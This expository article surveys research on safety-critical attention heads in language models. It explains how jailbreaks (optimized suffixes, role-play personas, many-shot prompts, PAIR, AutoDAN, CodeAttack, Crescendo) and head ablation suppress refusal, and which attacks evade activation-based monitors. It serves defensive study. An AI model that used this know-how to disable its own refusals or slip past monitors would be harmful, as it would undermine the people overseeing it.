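# Defending language models by monitoring or reinforcing safety-critical attention heads

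## Attention heads, refusal and jailbreaks

Attention heads are small units that run in parallel inside a language model and carry information from one part of a text to another. A safety head is an attention head that some test has identified as important for refusing harmful requests. Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, released in 2023, has 1,024 attention heads. In 2024 researchers reported that disabling just one could make the model answer many requests it would normally refuse, and several groups have since built defenses around safety heads. Some of these defenses monitor a few heads to detect misuse. Others reinforce the heads so that an attack or further training does less damage. The experiments use models whose weights anyone can download, because the experimenter has to alter the model's internals.

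### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with some hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7b-chat). Every layer has two parts. The attention part lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position's vector on its own. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, the layer computes

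$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The plus signs mean that each part of the layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between all the layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, emits one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

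Whatever a head adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can calculate how much of the total came from any given head. The result is slightly approximate because models also rescale the vector between steps. Most of the evidence about safety heads relies on this kind of calculation.

### What a head attends to and what it writes

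The attention formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, for machine translation. For each token a head computes three short vectors by multiplying the token's residual-stream vector by three learned matrices. They are the query, the key and the value. Stacking them for all tokens gives matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the head computes

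$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a range where training still works. Language models also hide later tokens from earlier ones. For a single position $i$, the softmax then turns the match between its query and each available key into a share:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad \sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}=1.$$

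$A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to token $j$. The shares sum to one, so when one token gains attention, others lose it. As an invented example, suppose a prompt has ten tokens of harmful request, each with a score of 2, and ten neutral tokens, each with a score of 0. The request gets 88% of the head's attention. If twenty more tokens that also score 2 are appended, the request's share drops to 32%, although its own scores have not changed. An attacker can therefore draw the head's attention away from the request by adding high-scoring tokens, without disguising the request itself.

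The other half of the head's work is what it does with the tokens it attends to. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write the head's output at position $i$ as

$$\text{Head}(x_i)=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j .$$

$W_V$ extracts a value from the source token, and $W_O$ projects the result back into the residual stream. The queries and keys (the QK circuit) determine the attention shares $A_{ij}$, while the values and output matrix (the OV circuit) determine what the head writes given those shares. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention share, then run again with those shares frozen. In their simplified attention-only model, the remaining computation is a linear function of the tokens.

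A head can fail by attending to the wrong tokens, even though its values and output matrix are sound, or by attending to the right tokens but writing too little. An experimenter can likewise remove a head by disrupting its attention or by suppressing its output, and the choice greatly affects the results.

### Refusal training and the refusal direction

A model trained only on internet text does not reliably refuse harmful prompts, so developers train it further to do so. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a supervised method in which the model learns to imitate the responses in a mix of ordinary prompts with answers and harmful prompts with polite refusals. The paper cites a finding that making about 5% of the training set refusal pairs is often enough for the model to respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. Preference training instead uses a better and a worse reply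 to each prompt and trains the model to favor the better one.

The training method makes a large difference to how often a model gives harmful answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested it on 420 prompts from a benchmark that includes direct and disguised harmful requests. Without this training, the model gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts. Supervised training reduced that to 34.3%, and a preference method called ORPO reduced it to 1.2%.

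What does this training leave behind in the model? An influential answer came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. Subtracting one average from the other gives a difference-in-means vector for each layer and position:

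$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

That yields many candidate vectors, one per layer and position. The researchers kept the one that best stopped refusals when deleted and caused them when added, with the least effect on other behavior. Researchers call this vector the refusal direction.

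Deleting it is a form of ablation, the general name for removing or suppressing a component to see what changes. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one, the operation is

$$x' = x-\hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}x,$$

which strips out the part of the residual stream that lies along $\hat{r}$ and leaves the rest. Across 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, this sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also built the deletion permanently into the weights. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model then complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but with only 22.6% when it had its default one. The setting of the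 prompt can move a headline number by a factor of three or more, which is worth remembering for everything that follows.

The formula is still commonly used. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but averages over prompts the model refused and prompts it did not, instead of harmful and harmless ones. These groupings differ whenever a model answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one.

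The name "refusal direction" may be imprecise. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple interpretation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 types of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, with safety refusals closer to each other than to refusals over a missing capability or a vague question. Steering the model along any of these directions nevertheless produces much the same trade-off between more refusal and more over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. The direction still works well enough for estimating how much a head contributes to refusal, using the inner product of the head's output with $\hat{r}$.

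### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe jailbreaking as transforming a harmful prompt that the model would refuse into another prompt. They count the attack as successful if the response fulfills the intent of the original prompt.

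The survey sorts prompt attacks into seven types by mechanism. Four kinds of attack matter most for work on attention heads. In an optimized-suffix attack, a search algorithm finds a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the end of a request. In a rewriting attack, a second language model repeatedly rephrases the request, often guided by the target's replies. Role-play attacks wrap the request in a persona or a fictional frame. Many-example attacks fill a long prompt with hundreds of demonstrations of the unwanted behavior. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) shows that their effectiveness grows with the number of demonstrations along a power law.

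The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The simplest way to judge replies is to search them for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count a success when none appear. But a reply can contain none of these phrases and still be incoherent or harmless. The alternative is a classifier, a second model trained to recognize harmful content. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported both scores. Xu and colleagues argue that, however replies are judged, the success rate leaves out a good deal, including whether an attack works reliably from one run to the next.

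Some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak tried, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to numerous universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. The report attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The models in the attention-head studies are far smaller and have only their own training as protection.

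In an early experiment linking jailbreaks to particular heads, Arditi and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, and a single optimized suffix that jailbroke it. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length as a control. Then they picked the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. These heads attended mainly to the instruction when it appeared alone or with a random string. When the optimized suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Because softmax attention weights sum to one, more attention to the suffix leaves less for the instruction. The researchers note that they tested only one suffix on one small model. Determining whether the eight heads caused the refusal or merely correlated with it would also require intervening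 on them directly.

### The study that started the search for safety heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, did so, and much of the later talk of safety heads goes back to their paper. They asked of every head in the model: if this one stops working, how much does the model's response to a harmful query change? Their Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, puts a number on it. For a harmful query $q$ and a head $h$ in a model with parameters $\theta$,

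$$\text{Ships}(q,h)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta\setminus h)\big).$$

Here $p(q;\theta)$ is the model's probability distribution over its output, and $\theta\setminus h$ is the same model without the head. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The procedure disables each head in turn, computes the score and ranks the heads by it. The scan took about 6 hours on one graphics processor because it doesn't generate full replies, compared with an estimated 850 hours for methods that do.

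The formula does not measure safety directly; a large score means only that removing the head shifted the output, in whatever direction. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a shift is probably toward compliance, because an aligned model answers harmful queries with very uniform refusals and most heads are redundant enough that losing one changes little. That is plausible for a model that refuses nearly everything to begin with, but it is still an inference, and the researchers checked it by generating replies and counting how many complied.

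Disabling the single top-scoring head in Llama-2-7b-chat, which makes up 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the average attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64 across three collections of plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Doing the same in Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a less guarded model built on the same base, raised the rate from 0.27 to 0.55.

Several details of the set-up affect how the 0.64 should be interpreted. The researchers gave the model each query in a bare question-and-answer template, without a system prompt or the special formatting Meta used in training. When they used the official format and a system prompt, the undamaged model answered none of the harmful queries, and disabling the head raised the rate to somewhat above 0.3. They also chose the head separately for each query, so the figure describes the worst head for each request rather than a single head that controls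 refusal for all of them. They judged replies by keyword, with extra rules that counted very short or repetitive replies as harmless. Those rules catch some of the nonsense a damaged model produces, but a fluent, evasive reply without any of the listed words would still have counted as a successful attack.

Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways. One multiplies the head's query or key matrix by a tiny number, which flattens all its scores to nearly zero. The softmax then gives every available token nearly equal weight, so the head outputs an average over all of them. The other shrinks the value matrix, which leaves the attention pattern intact but leaves the head with almost no output. Flattening the scores had by far the larger effect. In a variant of the test that picks one head for a whole collection of queries, it raised the success rate on one collection by 0.63, while shrinking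 the output raised it by 0.01. The two methods also produced almost entirely different lists of the top ten heads.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter for gathering the relevant information from the prompt. The result fits the suffix experiment, where the failure was also in the heads' attention. But a head with flattened attention still adds a blurred signal at full strength, so some of the damage may come from that signal rather than from losing what the head normally supplies.

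The collection-wide variant replaces the divergence with a comparison of internal states. It gathers the final-layer residual stream for all the harmful queries, extracts the main directions of variation with and without a given head, and measures the angle between them. Zhou and colleagues then use a search called Sahara, which adds heads one at a time, to look for groups whose joint removal does the most damage. Attack success peaked at around 0.72 with three heads removed, or about 0.018% of the parameters, then fell as more were removed, largely because the model started to produce gibberish. Most of the 1,024 heads made no visible difference when disabled alone, but one in the second layer had a clearly larger effect than any other. Scores on ordinary question-answering and reasoning tests dropped only a little, which is the researchers' main reason for calling the heads specific to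 safety.

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, which share a base model, also share many of their top safety heads. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of the base model and changed nothing else, it still refused about as well as before. They take this as a sign that these heads acquire much of their role before safety training, and that safety training mostly puts that role to use.

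The idea that refusal depends on a few identifiable parts of a model prompted four kinds of defense, although later studies disagree about how much any single head matters. The first monitors the heads. Yin and colleagues found that some heads still respond to harmful content after a jailbreak has succeeded, and they use these signals to flag the prompt without any training. The second restores the attention that a jailbreak has drawn away from the harmful request. The third spreads the safety function over more heads. Work cited by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that about 50 heads mediate safety in Llama models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly trains a redundant refusal mechanism, but does not single out heads. The fourth protects the heads' weights during fine-tuning, which can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless.

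## The case for reading harm signals that survive a jailbreak

A jailbreak only has to stop the model from refusing. A simple calculation on the model's activations may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If this harm signal is separate from refusal inside the model, a monitor can read it and block the prompt without relying on the model to refuse.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) contains an early version of this argument. The paper used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction in Vicuna-13B's activations that separated the two. Vicuna rejected only 65% of harmful instructions under a hand-written jailbreak that told it to start its reply in agreement, and only 16% under a jailbreak that used an optimized suffix. The direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy.

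Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found the harm and refusal signals at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests cluster together whether or not the model refuses them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, prompts cluster by whether the model will refuse. The researchers then appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and steered the model while it answered. Adding the harm direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although it makes the model refuse ordinary instructions. In some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was much weaker but the harm signal was still large.

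A classifier built on the harm signal in Qwen2 reached 75% accuracy on persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a trained guard model. None of this work looked at individual heads, but Yin and colleagues examined which heads lose their refusal signal when an attack succeeds and which keep it.

### Tracing refusal back to individual heads

The method starts from the refusal direction at a middle layer, layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat. Early layers rarely show a clear refusal direction of their own, so Yin and colleagues carry the mid-layer one backward. They rely on an identity that holds for any matrix $W$:

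$$\langle Wx, r\rangle = \langle x, W^{T}r\rangle.$$

To find out how far the output $Wx$ points along $r$, one can transform $r$ once and compare it directly with the input $x$. A head applies two matrices in a row, $W_V$ and then $W_O$, so the trace takes two steps per head and then sums over the heads of the layer:

$$r_v^{(l,h)}=\big(W_O^{(l,h)}\big)^{T}r^{(l)},\qquad r_{in}^{(l,h)}=\big(W_V^{(l,h)}\big)^{T}r_v^{(l,h)},\qquad r^{(l-1)}=\sum_h r_{in}^{(l,h)}.$$

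The first vector, $r_v$, is the pattern in a head's output that would contribute to the refusal direction. The second is the pattern in the head's input that would produce that output. The sum becomes the target for the layer below, and the procedure repeats down to layer 0.

This is an approximation, and it is rougher for early layers. It leaves out the MLPs and the rescaling between steps. As published, the recursion also follows only the influence that passes through the heads of every layer in between, so it omits the direct route, in which an early head's output stays in the residual stream until layer 12. The score for a head in layer 1 therefore depends on a much longer chain of products than the score for a head in layer 11.

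Each head then gets a score for each prompt $x$, the inner product of its output at the end of the instruction (before projection into the residual stream) with its own target:

$$s^{(l,h)}(x)=\big\langle o_{\text{EOI}}^{(l,h)}(x),\,r_v^{(l,h)}\big\rangle.$$

Yin and colleagues collect these scores on harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same requests inside a jailbreak that worked. The jailbreaks include optimized suffixes, prompts with many examples, rewriting by a second model (a method called PAIR), and AutoDAN, which evolves natural-sounding attack text with a genetic algorithm.

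Each pair consists of a plain request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it complies with. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, 378 met this condition for Llama-2 and only 176 (1.8%) for Llama-3-8B. The comparison is fair because both prompts in a pair ask for the same thing and only the outcome differs. However, all the findings about how attacks affect Llama-3-8B's heads come from those 176 unusual prompts.

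For every head, the researchers smooth the scores on each set into a density curve and measure how much two curves have in common with the overlap coefficient,

$$\text{OVL}=\int \min\big(p_1(x),p_2(x)\big)\,dx,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. They first keep the heads whose overlap between harmful and harmless prompts is below 0.5. Among these, they compare plain harmful prompts with successful attacks. A head with an overlap above 0.5 behaves much the same with or without the jailbreak. If the overlap is lower, the attack has changed the head's behavior, and the average score shows in which direction.

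### Suppressed heads and persistent heads

In Llama-3-8B, the procedure covers the 416 heads in layers 0 to 12. Eighty of them are steady, meaning they respond to harmful requests about as strongly under attack as without one. Another 21 respond to plain harmful requests but score lower when a jailbreak succeeds. Yin and colleagues call these Adversarially Compromised Heads, and this report calls them suppressed heads. More than 60% of them are in layers 0 to 3. A third group of 17 scores higher under attack than on the plain request, and most of these are in layers 5 to 12. The paper calls them Safety-Aligned Heads, and this report calls them persistent heads. The results for Llama-2 are similar, with 43 steady, 20 suppressed and 19 persistent heads out of 480.

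The counts depend heavily on the cutoff. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves Llama-3-8B with 7 suppressed and 8 persistent heads, while raising it to 0.6 gives 45 and 51. Yin and colleagues say their conclusions hold throughout this range. That may be true of the general pattern, but the set of 21 heads depends on the choice of cutoff. The ordering of heads by overlap is much more stable. When the researchers varied the smoothing of the density curves tenfold, the rank correlation with the original ordering never fell below 0.92.

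Why would the same jailbreak push some heads down and others up? Because a head's output is an attention-weighted sum over tokens, its score can be divided among the tokens it read. Write $A_k$ for the attention share that token $k$ receives from the end of the instruction, $v_k$ for its value vector, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the head's projection on harmless prompts. The token then contributes

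$$z_k=\frac{A_k}{\sigma}\,\big(r_v\cdot v_k-\mu\big).$$

Yin and colleagues summed the contributions of the request's own tokens separately from those of the template, the text the attacker put around the request. On the request tokens, the two groups of heads hardly differed, with medians within 0.15 of zero. On the template tokens, the median was about −1.5 for the suppressed heads and about +1.5 for the persistent heads.

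This result goes beyond the suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues, in which the attack drew attention away from the request. Lost attention alone would move a head's score back toward its level on harmless prompts. A contribution of −1.5 is below that level, so the template adds its own signal against refusal in these heads.

The attribution results give less support to the idea that the persistent heads keep recognizing the harmful request. Their extra activity comes from the jailbreak template, so they may be reacting more to its wording, such as talk of unrestricted personas and suspended rules, than to the request itself. Part of the split also arises because heads were grouped by whether attacks lowered or raised their scores. This may not matter for a monitor, since jailbreak wording is also worth flagging, but it would matter for an attack whose template looks ordinary.

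The researchers also tested how much of the surviving signal the persistent heads supply. They pushed the outputs of these heads against refusal during successful attacks and measured the average absolute activity of heads in the middle layers. It fell by 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2. The attacks themselves had already cut it by more than that, by 28% and 44% compared with the plain harmful requests. So the signal that survives is a weakened one, and most of it comes from somewhere other than the 17 or 19 persistent heads. The paper leaves open which other components sustain it. (Pushing the suppressed heads the same way makes the models comply with plain harmful requests, which bears on what causes refusal more than on what a monitor can read.)

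The much larger Llama-3-70B showed the same arrangement, with 62 suppressed heads in layers 0 to 6 and 83 persistent heads in layers 8 to 20. Only 40 attack pairs passed the filter for that model, and Yin and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### A detector that needs no training

The detector that Yin and colleagues built on these findings reads the model's activations once, at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It does not use the layer-by-layer trace. It takes each head's output after projection into the residual stream and measures how far it points along the mid-layer refusal direction. Then it standardizes the result, $s$, using the head's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on harmless prompts:

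$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

A score of 3 means that the head stands three standard deviations above its usual level on harmless prompts. This step is necessary because heads work on very different scales, and a loud head would otherwise drown out a quiet but more informative one. The detector considers only components whose overlap between harmful and harmless prompts is below 0.3, a set that runs to hundreds in every model and so goes far beyond the persistent heads. It then ranks their scores from the highest, $z_{(1)}$, downward, averages the first $m$ and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

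$$\frac{z_{(1)}+z_{(2)}+\dots+z_{(m)}}{m}>\tau.$$

In an invented example, a detector averages the two highest of three head scores ($m=2$) and flags a prompt if the average exceeds 2.5. On a plain harmful request, the heads score 4, 3 and 5, so the top two average 4.5 and the detector flags the prompt. A jailbreak then lowers the third head's score from 5 to −1. The top two scores are now 4 and 3, which average 3.5, so the detector still flags the prompt. An average of all three would have fallen from 4 to 2 and missed it. Using only the highest scores excludes the suppressed head, so it doesn't pull down the average of the other two. But if the attack also lowered the first head's score to −1, the top two scores would be 3 and −1, which average 1, and the detector would miss the prompt.

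"Training-free" means no one trains a classifier or changes the model. The method still needs labeled examples to choose the components, and the researchers set $m$ and $\tau$ to whatever worked best on validation data. The best settings vary widely between models.

Yin and colleagues tested the detector on ten public datasets, seven of general harmful content and three of deliberate attacks, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. A perfect detector has a macro-F1 of 1, and one that flags everything or nothing has 0.333. The table gives averages weighted by dataset size. In the middle column, a refusal by the model counts as a detection.

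| Model | Its own refusals | Detector reading its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |

The gains are largest where the model's own refusals are poor. On SALAD-Bench, a large collection of attacks, Gemma-2B's refusals score 0.270, which is worse than flagging nothing, while the detector reading the same model's activations scores 0.976. This is the best evidence for the argument, because the activations on those prompts carried nearly all the information about harm that a monitor would need, even though the model's behavior carried almost none.

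Trained guard models are stronger baselines. On the same weighted average, the Llama-3-8B detector scores 0.888, WildGuard 0.880, Qwen3Guard 0.877, and two versions of Llama Guard 0.599 and 0.666. The detector leads WildGuard only because of ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations that makes up a fifth of the weight, where it scores 0.804 against 0.707. WildGuard does better on all three collections of deliberate attacks: 0.970 against 0.964 on SALAD-Bench, 0.978 against 0.943 on WildJailbreak, and 0.922 against 0.891 on the attack portion of HarmBench. The detector's practical advantage is that it takes less compute, because it reuses a pass through the model that has to happen anyway, whereas a guard model is a second model to run.

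Llama-2-7B has the weakest detector of the seven, at 0.752, even though it is one of the two models in which Yin and colleagues mapped the head groups in most detail. On the HarmBench attacks, the detector scores 0.797, slightly below the 0.832 for Llama-2's own refusals. Finding persistent heads in a model evidently does not guarantee a good detector for it.

The detector clearly outperformed other methods that need no training. On Qwen-7B it scored 0.856, compared with 0.741 for GradientCuff, which has to compute gradients, and 0.611 for a conditional steering method. However, the benchmark attacks were all fixed in advance, without knowledge of the detector. The detector also raised false alarms on more than half of a separate set of deliberately tricky harmless prompts.

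### Signals earlier in the prompt and in other layers

Yin and colleagues read the model at the end of the prompt, where an attacker's added text has the most influence. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at earlier tokens as well. They ran a small Qwen model on pairs such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied internal states from the harmful run into the harmless one, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless question. Across 40 pairs, copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. The effect faded over the following tokens and recovered only partly at the last one.

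Such a signal should survive some attacks because earlier positions in the model cannot attend to later tokens. A suffix added after the request therefore cannot change anything the model computed while processing the request, only how later positions use it. This does not hold for templates that come before the request, or for attacks that reword it.

Hu and colleagues trained a detector called SALO on the activations of a band of layers, using about 5,500 ordinary prompts with the jailbreaks filtered out. They set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set full of safe questions that sound unsafe. SALO flagged 98.8% of AutoDAN attacks on Mistral-7B, which withstood 3.2% of them on its own. It flagged 85.4% of optimized-suffix attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 64.2% for a simple linear probe. The 85.4% is harder to interpret because the model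 withstood 88.3% of those attacks without help, and the detection rate counts both failed and successful attacks.

SALO also keeps only the strongest response across all tokens. Replacing this maximum with an average cut detection of AutoDAN on Llama from 100% to zero. As with Yin and colleagues' $m$ highest scores, the useful signal is concentrated in a few places, so averaging over everything dilutes it. Hu and colleagues point out that any monitor of this kind may have no recognition of harm to read if the model cannot decode a request, for example one written in Base64.

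Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, cast a wider net and made weaker assumptions. They never computed a refusal direction. For each layer of eight models they stacked the activations into a three-dimensional block of numbers, indexed by prompt, token position and vector entry, and approximated it as a sum of 20 simple components:

$$\mathcal{X}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{20}a_r\circ b_r\circ c_r.$$

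The vectors $a_r$ give the strength of each component in each prompt, so each prompt is represented by 20 numbers. A small classifier trained on these numbers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts with consistently high F1 scores, even in early layers. This worked for both the combined output of the attention heads and the output of whole layers.

They then used the classifier to intervene in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that someone had already stripped of its refusals, so that any improvement would have to come from the intervention. At every layer, the system estimated the probability that the prompt was a jailbreak, and it skipped the layers where this exceeded 0.7. Skipping whole layer outputs stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. Skipping only the attention parts stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 proper answers. The gap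 suggests that a monitor or intervention confined to attention misses something relevant in the rest of the layer.

"Stopped" is a generous label because it includes replies that were cut off, repetitive or incoherent. The results also don't include a rate for the same 100 jailbreaks without any skipping. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks. Nearly all were persona and role-play prompts, and none used optimized suffixes or PAIR.

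Three of the eight models were base models such as GPT-J, which had no training to refuse anything, and the classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in those too. It may be detecting the recognizable style of these jailbreaks, which a model can represent without representing harm. The study can't rule this out because it compared jailbreaks with ordinary harmless prompts, not with harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. It is good evidence that common jailbreaks leave a readable trace in many kinds of model, but weak evidence that the trace is a recognition of harm. The same uncertainty applies to the persistent heads, which respond strongly to template tokens.

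### Attacks that weaken the harm signal as well

Some jailbreaks weaken the harm signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured how closely a model's activations at the end of the instruction match a harmfulness direction, and found that many jailbreaks reduced the match substantially. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. A large reduction wasn't necessary for a jailbreak to succeed, since one persona prompt worked on Qwen 14B 96.88% of the time with a smaller reduction.

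*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured harm and refusal signals separately under three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The DAN persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, which supports monitoring the harm signal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, pushed the harm signal below zero but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both signals so much that its prompts were close to harmless ones. A monitor that reads only the harm signal at the end of the instruction would therefore work well against DAN but poorly against PAIR and CodeAttack.

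*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues from such differences that no single explanation will cover all jailbreaks. Its method starts from one successful jailbreak and restores individual features at individual tokens to their values in the plain request until the model refuses again. On a Llama chat model, this took six changes on average. This small number supports the view that a jailbreak leaves most of the refusal machinery working. But the method searches for a new set of changes for each prompt, while a monitor's designers must choose its components in advance.

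One remedy is to keep reading the model's activations after it begins to reply. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the response. For DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong again, and the replies clustered with other harmful text. For CodeAttack, the signals returned only weakly, but enough to distinguish the replies from harmless ones. Harm that the model had failed to detect in the request was therefore detectable in its activations as it answered. This came too late for the model to change its response on its own, but a monitor could still stop the output.

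Reading the reply helps much less when the attacker spreads the request over a conversation. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, an attack that opens with innocent questions and builds on the model's own answers. In one example, the conversation moves from Finnish defenses in the Winter War to Molotov cocktails and ends by asking how the Finns made them. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, on Llama-3-8B's activations during harmless and harmful replies to single prompts. It was 99.7% accurate on unseen single-prompt replies. They then applied it to the final, harmful reply in each of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping the reply's text fixed and varying how much of the preceding conversation was included. As more turns were included, the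 probe classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and with the full conversation the reply looked more harmless than harmful.

Five conversations are a small sample, and a probe trained on multi-turn attacks might detect a signal that this one missed. But the readings were nearly identical when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single user prompt, so the result did not depend on the model treating the earlier answers as its own.

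## The case for training probes on a few heads and steering the reply

Yin and colleagues' training-free detector compares heads with a fixed refusal direction and raises an alarm when enough of them score high. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) instead trains a small classifier on each head, keeps the heads whose classifiers work best, and uses their combined score to change what the model writes. This defense doesn't change the model's weights or the user's prompt, and it needs no second model.

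Song and colleagues started from an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for helpfulness without safety data. On two sets of plain harmful requests, over 45% of its replies were still refusals or only slightly helpful. They infer that pretraining gives a model some awareness of harm even without training to refuse. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a model can also give a slightly helpful reply because it lacks the knowledge to do better. For a defense, it matters more whether a classifier can find a usable signal in such a model.

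### Where in the layer to probe

Song and colleagues trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in AEGIS-2, a dataset of about 33,000 manually labeled examples. They placed the probes at 15 positions in every layer of the uncensored model, covering the residual stream, the attention part and the MLP. Specialized guard models have published accuracies below 0.82 on this dataset. The probes matched or beat them at most positions, so information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model.

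Among the 15 positions probed, head outputs, taken before projection into the residual stream, gave the lowest accuracy when averaged across heads but the highest when only the top few heads were used. The average is likely low because most heads do work unrelated to harm. The top heads likely do well because a head's output in this model has only 128 entries, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream, so a probe on a well-chosen head has much less irrelevant information to ignore.

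Luck may explain part of the gap. The model has 1,024 heads but only 32 layers, so searching over heads gives far more chances to find a probe that fits the data by accident. But the same ordering appeared in other versions of Llama-3.1-8B and with different training data, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Sixteen probes and one risk score

For head $i$ in layer $l$, the probe takes the head output $a_i^{(l)}$ at the last token of the prompt and computes

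$$p_i^{(l)}=\sigma\big(w_i^{(l)}\cdot a_i^{(l)}+b_i^{(l)}\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

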